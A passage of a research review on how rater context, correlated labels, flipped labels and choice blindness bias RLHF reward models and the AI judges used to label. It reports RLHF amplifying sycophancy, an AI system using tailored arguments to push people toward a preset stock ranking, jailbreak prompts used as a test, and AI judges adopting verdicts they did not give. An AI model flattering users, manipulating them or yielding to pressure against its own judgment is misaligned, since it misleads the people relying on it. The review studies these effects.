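A stays ahead only while hurried labels make up less than about 40% of the total, so a developer could reverse the ranking by tightening a deadline, without changing the raters or the responses. If the missing exception matters, the judgment raters made when calm is the better one, and the reward model has learned an error.

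Averaging probabilities also gives strong preferences less weight than averaging margins would. If calm raters favored A by 4.0 and hurried raters favored B by 2.0, the average margin would be 1.0 in A's favor. But calm raters would choose A 98% of the time and hurried raters 12% of the time, which averages to 55%, so the fitted margin would be only 0.2.

### Shared conditions and the effective number of labels

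Raters who work under the same deadline tend to err together, so each extra label adds less information than an independent one would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure the loss with a formula from survey statistics. For n labels in which any two have correlation ρ,

effective number of labels = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 labels and a correlation of 0.05, this gives 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. A million labels collected under the same conditions would still give about 20, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Chance would typically move A's share by about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent labels.

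A correlation as small as 0.05 can matter, and the tax example produces one of about 0.06 if raters do each batch either entirely calmly or entirely in a hurry, with equal odds. A shared deadline is enough to cause this, even if the raters never talk to one another. Spreading the work out helps a great deal. Ten separate batches of 100 labels, each with a correlation of 0.05 inside the batch, carry about as much information as 168 independent labels.

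Correlation among raters makes the average less certain but does not shift it. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, strained raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 points more likely to favor one kind of response. The overall share shifts by three points whether the correlation is 0 or 0.2. Many independent batches would therefore give a precise estimate of a biased average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so these figures illustrate its possible effects without establishing how large the problem is.

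### Hidden context

The same averaging happens whenever something affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. Its examples include who the rater is, the day of the week and which criterion the rater applied. The elicitation context also fits this definition.

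They prove that training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's score is zero, so each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted average rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model free to give each response any score. Zermelo derived the identity behind the proof long before RLHF, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

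The order of two responses can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. The tax example could also include a response C, which is accurate but so dense that hurried raters almost always reject it.

| Comparison | Margin when calm | Margin when hurried | Share for the first response, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | −0.6 | 47.7% |
| A against C | 0.2 | 3.4 | 75.9% |
| B against C | −0.2 | 4.0 | 71.6% |

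If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 61.8% of its comparisons on average and B wins 62.0%, so B ranks first. Adding a reworded copy of C that raters treat exactly like the original raises A's average to 66.5% and B's to 65.2%, so A ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. With labels from only one context, the copy would not change the ranking, because the Bradley–Terry model could fit every pair exactly. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in practice, since language models often give the same answer in slightly different words.

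Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training still ranks responses by their average value if the context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently. A rater's randomly wandering attention roughly fits this condition, but a deadline that makes raters favor confident responses does not, because it helps some responses more than others.

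They also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. In their example, an AI assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 points to the 20% who could use it and minus 1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. The information is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out.

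For about half of the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the rest they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matches raters on helpfulness |
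|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gets no signal of which question the raters were answering, so it learns a compromise between the two. It scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The two halves of the data differ in the kinds of conversation they contain as well as in the question asked. The test also covers only the reward models' scores rather than a trained assistant's behavior.

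The mixing can be detected with reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the two combined.

### Why choices alone cannot separate values from biases

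A 47.7% share for A could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from one group that is nearly indifferent. Pairwise labels can't always distinguish these two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, cites a proof that identifying the separate preferences of raters who differ requires rankings of at least three responses.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even enough data to predict every rater's choice in every context would not reveal what the raters value. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into choices and contains all the person's biases. A developer sees only the choices, and many combinations of values and biases produce the same ones.

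Consider a rater who always picks the longer response. A natural explanation is that she values accuracy and uses length as a shortcut for judging it. Her choices fit these explanations equally well:

- She values length and chooses perfectly.
- She values nothing, and picks the longer response out of habit.
- She dislikes length, and always chooses what she likes least.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. The three odd explanations are about as short as any can be, because each needs little more than a description of the choices themselves. The natural explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Worse, replacing a person's values with their exact opposite,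 and reversing the planner to match, adds almost nothing to the program, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that many explanations fit the same choices, but they only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and their results hold only for languages they consider reasonable.

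Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can work out one another's preferences because they share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, which they did not get from observation alone. Developers can learn about raters' values in the same way if they add an assumption, for example that more time to read does not make a judgment worse. They could not derive this from the labels, but it is plausible, and it is enough to decide which verdict on the tax answers to trust.

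*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies labels from raters who each favor some attribute, such as length, by their own fixed amount. If enough raters have judged the same pairs, researchers can tell from the labels how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased the raters are on average. A bias that all the raters share therefore stays hidden, for the same reason that labels from many contexts can't show which context is free of error.

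### How optimization enlarges a small bias

The reward model's scores then guide the training of the language model. Under the usual objective, with its penalty of strength τ for straying from the starting model, the best possible result changes the odds of producing A rather than B as follows:

new odds = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the careful tax answer and the confident one, and τ is 0.1. If all the labels came from calm raters, the margin of 0.4 would multiply the odds of the careful answer by 55, and the trained model would give that answer 98% of the time. With the even mix, the margin of −0.09 reduces the careful answer's share to 28%. Only 52% of the labels favored the confident answer, but the trained model gives it 72% of the time. A smaller τ would widen this gap.

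*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends this reasoning to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic response agrees, while an accurate one explains that muscle cannot turn into fat.

They prove that training increases any behavior that goes along with higher reward among the starting model's own responses. For sycophancy, let p be the share of responses that agree with the user's mistake. Let W₁ be the average of exp(score / τ) among those responses, and W₀ the same average among responses that correct the mistake. Then

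new share that agree = p × W₁ / (p × W₁ + (1 − p) × W₀)

The share of agreeing responses rises whenever W₁ is larger than W₀. If τ is 0.1 and every agreeing response scores 0.2 higher, a starting share of 30% rises to 76%, while a starting share of 1% rises to only 7%. A biased reward therefore adds the most percentage points when the starting model already gives both kinds of response fairly often.

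Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. With 64 candidates, a response that outscores 99% of the starting model's output becomes about 34 times as likely to appear, while one that outscores only 90% becomes about one-twelfth as likely. How often a behavior appears after selection therefore depends on how common it is among the very highest-scoring responses.

This can make the result hard to predict from average scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so light optimization makes it more common. Stronger optimization favors the rare corrections that score 5, so agreement becomes less common.

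Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, the gap in average score equals the average margin in those comparisons, which is different from the share of wins. For example, if nine in ten agreeing responses win 60% of the time and the rest win 2% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but scores slightly lower on average, because the rest lose by such a large margin.

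They suggest that the conditions of asking could create this bias, because a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief may prefer the response that repeats it. This should happen most often when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, so they conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent labeling does, though they have not tested this.

Their experiments cover the later steps. They used a large set of prompts in which the user made a mistake or an unfounded challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common as N grew, and on the rest it made sycophancy less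 common. This supports the claim that the reward gap between the two kinds of response predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls.

The result from Shapira and colleagues is weaker evidence about the size of the problem. They used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the agreeing ones may also have sounded more encouraging, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that tone. The reward models also scored the accurate response higher on most prompts, so human feedback did not train them to reward agreement in general.

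Ferrara and colleagues could measure more directly how much training enlarges a bias, because they introduced the bias themselves. They signed pairs of responses with first names associated with a gender and a race, then simulated 60 raters who favored certain names by an average of about 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to win 73% of comparisons between equally good responses. They then trained a language model on these preferences with DPO. The model used favored and unfavored names equally often before training, and used the favored ones with a probability of 0.96 afterward. That probability corresponds to a margin of 3.2 on the same scale, about three times the bias in the labels.

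Length shows a similar pattern with human labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an estimate that an AI judge that prefers longer responses would match 57% of the human labels from Arena, which is only a slight skew. It also cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Biased labels and wrong labels reach the reward model in the same form, so Wu reversed labels to test how much corruption a reward model can tolerate. He built reward models from two language models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), and trained them on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. In the main experiment, he flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, trained several copies of each model and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

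Wu estimated from the results that flipping 16.3% of labels would halve the average reward margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% would halve it for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs where it scored the preferred response higher, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It dropped to the level of guessing only at 50%.

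Larger models also seem to tolerate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on another dataset. With 25% random noise in the labels, its score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804.

Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in the model's preferences on individual pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's preference reversed on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped it reversed on 20%. Some reversals made the model wrong and others made it right, so they partly canceled out in the accuracy figure. Two models trained without flipped labels from different random starts would also differ on some pairs, so label errors may not explain every reversal.

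The flips also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest margins. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the training signal in both models and reversed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the large-margin pairs reversed it on 23%, about the same as random flips. This matters because AI judges in another of Wu's experiments were easier to sway when their initial preference was weak, and people may be too.

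Wu concludes that structured errors do far more harm than random ones. The comparison supports this only for errors on close pairs, since flipping all the clear pairs is just as structured and did little extra harm. Wu attributes the difference to close pairs supplying most of the learning signal. That explanation is incomplete, because a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the current scores more strongly and so produces a larger correction. The cause is still uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that errors on close pairs are harmless.

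To test whether corrupted labels affect a system's output, Wu had another language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the DeBERTa reward models to select among them, and scored the selections with the clean reward model. Best-of-N selection raised the clean model's score by 0.335 when the selecting model was also clean, by less as corruption increased, and by essentially nothing when half the labels had been flipped. Yet the scores each corrupted model assigned to its own selections kept rising as N, the number of candidate responses, grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

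The result at 50% was inevitable, because flipping half the labels at random leaves nothing to learn. The losses at lower rates are more informative. But the clean model is an imperfect standard, because it learned from the same noisy dataset and tends to score longer responses higher. Wu also chose among 64 finished responses instead of running full reinforcement learning, which could do more damage.

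### Smaller margins and reversed rankings

Wu treats the shrinking margin as a loss of reward signal. But a smaller margin alone doesn't mean that the reward model ranks responses worse. Like the slips of raters who hit the wrong button, random flips shrink margins but keep the order as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. If a fraction s of labels flips, a share of P for response A changes as follows:

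new share = (1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P) = s + (1 − 2s) × P

If labels are flipped at Wu's rate of 16.3%, a 90% preference becomes 77%. The ranking stays the same, but the margin in log-odds falls by almost half, from 2.2 to 1.2.

The calculation fits the smaller model fairly well, but not the larger one. With 32.6% of labels flipped, a reward model that exactly reproduced the observed shares would keep at most 35% of any margin, but Gemma kept 50% on average. Real reward models evidently don't fit the shares that closely.

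Random flips still do harm when data are limited, because they make each label less informative. If a share s of the labels is flipped, each label on a close pair carries only (1 − 2s)² as much information about the original margin. Flipping 16.3% of these labels therefore loses as much information as discarding 55% of them, and flipping 32.6% as much as discarding 88%. This may explain why DeBERTa relied more on length as the labels got worse. In principle, a developer can compensate by collecting more labels, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) offers training methods with guarantees for flip rates below one half.

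A shift in one direction has a different effect from random flips. The table compares random flips with a context that moves every margin by 0.5 toward response B.

| Original share for A | After 16.3% random flips | After a shift of 0.5 toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| 60% | 56.7% | 47.6% |
| 55% | 53.4% | 42.6% |

The shift does less than the flips to the clear preference, but it reverses both close ones.

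The average margin may not reveal such a shift. Suppose the context favors longer responses. The margin then grows in pairs where the longer response was already better, and shrinks or changes sign in pairs where the shorter one was better. These effects can cancel in the average even though the ranking of many close pairs changes. Accuracy may not reveal the shift either if the test labels come from the same context, because the labels will have the same bias as the reward model.

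## Why raters do not reliably notice the influence

A biased label would be easier to correct if the rater could recognize the influence and report it. If she told the developer that a deadline had made her skim, or that a suggestion on the screen had drawn her toward response B, the developer could collect those labels again. But psychologists have studied such influences since the 1970s and found that people often miss them. The best-known experiments test whether people notice that someone has replaced their choice, not whether they recognize what influenced it.

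### Identical stockings

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

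A four-to-one ratio is a margin of nearly 1.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, about eight times the bonus for the last panel in PRISM-X. The size is uncertain because there were only 52 people, but the right-hand item also had an advantage when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson found both effects by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. They aren't sure of the cause, but people may have held off choosing until they had seen everything, as shoppers do.

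People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another experiment, 152 students read an excerpt from a novel in which a baby drowns, some with and some without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the excerpt's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased that impact.

People can even reverse cause and effect. Students watched an interview in which a teacher with a foreign accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, although the traits were essentially the same in both versions. Similarly, a rater might judge a friendly response more accurate because she likes its tone,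 then sincerely report that she chose it for its accuracy.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies don't show how often such mistakes happen. But they add that their own predictions about which features would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. A developer's guess about which parts of a rating screen are harmless may be no more accurate.

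*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study is not evidence against introspection, because introspection gives people access to the process of deciding but not to its causes. A shopper might accurately recall comparing the sheerness of two pairs without knowing why the pair on the right seemed better. This is a fair defense of introspection, but a developer needs to know what caused a rater's choice, and even a perfect record of her thoughts would not show what she would have chosen with a different layout.

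### Features that people know they are weighing

People can report much more about features they consciously compare. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, each described in a table of nine features such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from their choices.

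The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which made their task easy, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices and tried to infer the weights did worse, so participants were probably not just working out their weights from their own behavior. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was only 0.44.

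This result is compatible with the stockings study. The table listed every feature that could matter, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues note that people may be less aware of influences that are presented less explicitly. A rater may therefore know that she values accuracy over warmth without knowing that she also favors whichever response appears last.

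### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the choice attributed to you is not the one you made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the idea in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph instead.

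Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, not counting two people who saw how the trick worked. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were less alike, but they were more likely to notice one when they could take as long as they wanted to choose.

The researchers counted a swap as noticed at the time if the participant gave any sign that something was wrong. Afterward they asked increasingly specific questions and finally explained the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something could pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting all these later reports, even from people who also picked out photographs that nobody had swapped, raised the share of swaps counted as noticed to at most 26%. The opening question, about whether anything had seemed odd, added only one detection. The measured level of awareness depended heavily on how the researchers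 asked about it.

People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

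Participants corrected or questioned 41% of the reversals immediately. The figure rises to 47% when it includes reversals where they said only during the debriefing that something had felt wrong. When they noticed a reversal, they rarely suspected a trick and usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

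People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions in general as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else. Hall and colleagues chose issues that were prominent in the Swedish news, so many participants probably had existing opinions to compare with the page. A rater who reads two unfamiliar chatbot responses usually has no such opinion.

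### Wu's swapped responses

Wu adapted the method to preference labeling. His 50 participants, recruited through the research site Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, after the participant had chosen, Wu showed one response on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected.

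Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu also compared each justification with both responses to see which one it described.

| What the justification matched | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
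| The response swapped in | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared two answers to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about Venus appearing as a bright star in the morning. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about brightness.

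Only the 21% of justifications that followed the swapped text clearly show people defending a choice they didn't make. Wu interprets the 34.5% that matched the original choice as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that some participants already had a reason in mind when they clicked and typed it without reading the new page. The vague justifications could also have come from people who barely looked at the new page. Participants who didn't read it could not have noticed the swap, however well they understood their own preferences.

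After the task, participants answered a questionnaire and then read an explanation of the swaps. Twenty of the 50 showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven had pointed out at least one during the task, and nine others had pointed out none but described the swaps in the questionnaire. Even the eleven reported only 18 of their 44 swaps.

The study's design probably made swaps hard to notice. Participants saw only one response on the justification page, so they had to compare it with their memory of the other. Wu acknowledges that professional labeling platforms often keep both responses visible. He also excluded only pairs with nearly identical texts, so some swaps may have changed little in substance.

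AI models coded the justifications. Two models agreed perfectly on which ones pointed out a swap, which is plausible for such a simple task. But they counted only explicit statements, so a participant who was puzzled by the response but only criticized it would have counted as missing the swap. Deciding which response a justification describes is harder. When three more AI models reviewed the justifications coded as matching the swapped text, Wu changed the category of 13, so the 21% figure is less certain than the 9% figure.

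### From missed swaps to wrong labels

The swaps took place after participants had chosen and did not change their recorded choices, so the 182 missed swaps produced no wrong labels. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

Wu argues that raters who don't report a swap corrupt the training signal, but that would happen only if the recorded label had also changed. For the same reason, the 91% can't be compared with the flip rates in his training experiments, where he reversed labels.

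Software errors can reverse labels. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings come from an AI model rather than people. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. Researchers found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. Wu's experiment suggests that if a similar bug affected human labels, showing raters their recorded choices one at a time would catch few errors.

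A missed swap could also affect later labels if it changes what people prefer. Wu cites experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's later choices and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions in Sweden. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions when they used the method in Argentina.

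Missing a swap is also different from missing the influence of a question's wording or layout. A rater can detect a swap by comparing the page with her memory of what she chose. But if an AI suggestion leads her to choose response B, the next page correctly says that she chose B, so there is no mismatch to detect. With a perfect memory she would catch every one of Wu's swaps, but to know how the suggestion affected her choice, she would have to know what she would have chosen without it.

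The stockings study therefore resembles the rater's situation more closely than the swap experiments do, although it is older and smaller. But choice blindness shows that people can give a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how they chose. In Wu's experiment, the justifications on missed swaps were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. So a sensible written justification is weak evidence that nothing improper influenced a label.

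### Noticing without saying so

Participants who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring people's pupils, which widen in response to surprise. In one experiment, 41 people completed 30 trials, each time choosing the more beautiful of two color photographs. On eight trials, a computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. Another 23 people did a similar task with black-and-white pictures of faces.

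After revealing the trick, Grassi and colleagues gave participants a sheet showing all the pairs and asked them to mark the swapped ones. In the photograph experiment, participants marked 115 of the 138 swaps that the researchers had not counted as reported at the time, and rarely marked a pair that had not been swapped. In the face experiment, they marked only 20 of 68 such swaps. Across both experiments, they marked about 66% of the unreported swaps.

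| Experiment | Swaps reported at the time | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | 41% | 47% |
| Wu, AI responses | 9% | not measured for each swap |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 72% |

The rates of immediate reporting in the last two rows are high partly because there were many swaps, and people become suspicious after the first few. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap at the time, but 31 identified it afterward.

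Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when participants did not report the swap. This suggests that they registered something, though not necessarily consciously. Grassi and colleagues note that an earlier study found a similar response and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they did not detect the change. The researchers call this "unconscious detection".

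The memory test and the interviews are better evidence of awareness. Ten people in the photograph experiment reported no swaps at the time. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Other participants initially thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. People can therefore defend a choice that they know they didn't make.

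The memory test may also overstate how much people noticed at the time. Once participants knew about the swaps, they could identify one by remembering which picture they had preferred and which one the computer had displayed, even if they had not compared the two before. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and caution that their results may not fully apply to experiments that rely on sleight of hand.

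The 66% figure shouldn't be applied to Wu's missed swaps, because a photograph is easier to remember than a paragraph of chatbot text. But some of his participants probably noticed more than they reported, since nine described the swaps only when asked in the questionnaire. Whether raters miss a problem or notice it and stay silent matters for choosing a remedy, although Wu calls the distinction immaterial because a platform records the same label either way. Raters who stay silent might use a button for reporting errors, which would be useless to raters who notice nothing.

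In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people reported fewer swaps when they had been less sure of their choice. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident but false explanations to decisions that rest on weak internal evidence. Raters are therefore likely to explain their choices least reliably on close pairs, where a small influence is enough to change the label.

### Whether reflection helps

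Asking raters to think about their reasons, a seemingly obvious remedy, can change the judgment itself. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons draws attention to features that are easy to put into words, whether or not those features matter most to the person.

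The experts' ranking is a debatable standard for what a student should enjoy, so the result is stronger evidence that reflection changes judgments than that it makes them worse. Asking raters to write a reason before choosing is also part of the elicitation context, because it might similarly lead them to favor a response with a strength that is easy to name, such as a clear list, over one that is better in ways they find hard to describe.

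Reflection can also fail because people tend to check themselves for bias by examining their conscious thoughts, where an influence such as position may not appear. A rater who remembers thinking only about accuracy may sincerely conclude that the layout had no effect on her. People also tend to think that they are less biased than others, a tendency that the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named the "bias blind spot."

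People also overestimate their ability to notice a swap. Johansson and colleagues described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them thought they would notice the swap. So when raters say they would recognize an influence, that is poor evidence that they would.

Skilled guidance may help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A first person access*, repeated a choice blindness experiment, in which participants' choices are secretly swapped. For some choices, an expert interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about 20% that they report for the original protocol. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

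Better memory could also explain the improvement. Describing a choice in detail should help people remember which option they picked, and that is all they need to catch a swap. The interview may not help them learn why they picked it. A stronger test would use a known influence, such as the right-hand position in the stockings study, and check whether guided participants could name or resist it. These interviews would be too slow for most labeling, though a developer could use them on a small sample.

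A simple warning may be less effective than guidance. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel reports that people still fail to detect false feedback when the instructions tell them to look for it, although Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their own participants would spot the swaps immediately if they knew to look for them. Warned raters might do even worse with a biased question, because it gives them no false feedback to find.

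### Advice that changes decisions but not ratings of the adviser

A developer could instead ask raters what they thought of an AI suggestion, but their answers may not show how much it influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides evidence that a suggestion can have a substantial influence on people who didn't find it convincing. In the study, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI system and ranked them again. The stocks were similar enough that any order was defensible. The AI system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

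The AI system tailored its arguments to the demographic details and values of half the participants, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. Of the participants who saw tailored arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds that participants moved further toward the AI system's ranking.

Yet participants who heard tailored arguments did not rate the AI system detectably higher on any of seven measures, including correctness, trustworthiness and response quality. With 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so it doesn't show that the ratings were identical. People whose original ranking was further from the recommendation moved more toward it, even though they judged the advice less correct.

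However, participants had some awareness of the influence, as those who heard tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced. Asking whether the AI system had affected their decision therefore revealed an influence that asking about the system's quality did not.

The shoppers, by contrast, denied any influence even when interviewers asked directly about position. One likely reason is that an AI system arguing for a ranking is openly trying to persuade, while few people would expect stockings to look better at the right-hand end of a row. If so, raters' reports should be more useful for detecting the effect of an explicit AI recommendation than the effect of order or layout. The evidence for this is only suggestive because the two studies are so different, and Rahman and colleagues studied investment decisions, not comparisons of chatbot responses.

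## Why AI judges do not reliably detect the shift

The people in the swap experiments had to remember which response they had picked, but an AI judge's earlier verdict stays in the conversation word for word. Some AI judges use this record to catch almost every misreported choice. Recognizing what influenced a choice is harder, because the conversation doesn't record it.

### Fifteen judges and a misreported choice

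Wu had fifteen models from eight providers compare 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and give reasons for each verdict. In the next message of the same conversation, Wu misreported the verdict, disagreed with it or repeated it correctly. The misreport was phrased in a friendly way, so a model that had chosen response B would read "Great, so you preferred Response A", followed by a request to explain what made A stronger. In a further test, the models gave their first verdict as a letter without reasons before reading the misreport.

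| What the model read after its verdict | How often it accepted the other response |
|---|---|
| A calm misreport, after a verdict with reasons | At most 1.5% in nine models, 4.1% to 33% in six |
| A calm misreport, after a bare letter | 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1 (up from 1.5%), still near zero in six models |
| An opinion that the other response was much better, with advice to reconsider | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

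The last row leaves out two models because a coding error gave them a message that both misreported their choice and disagreed with it. The boundary between the nine models and the other six is not sharp. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies, and a second AI model sorted about 4% of the misreport trials differently. That much disagreement makes the difference between 1.5% and 4.1% uncertain, but 33% is still clearly higher than both.

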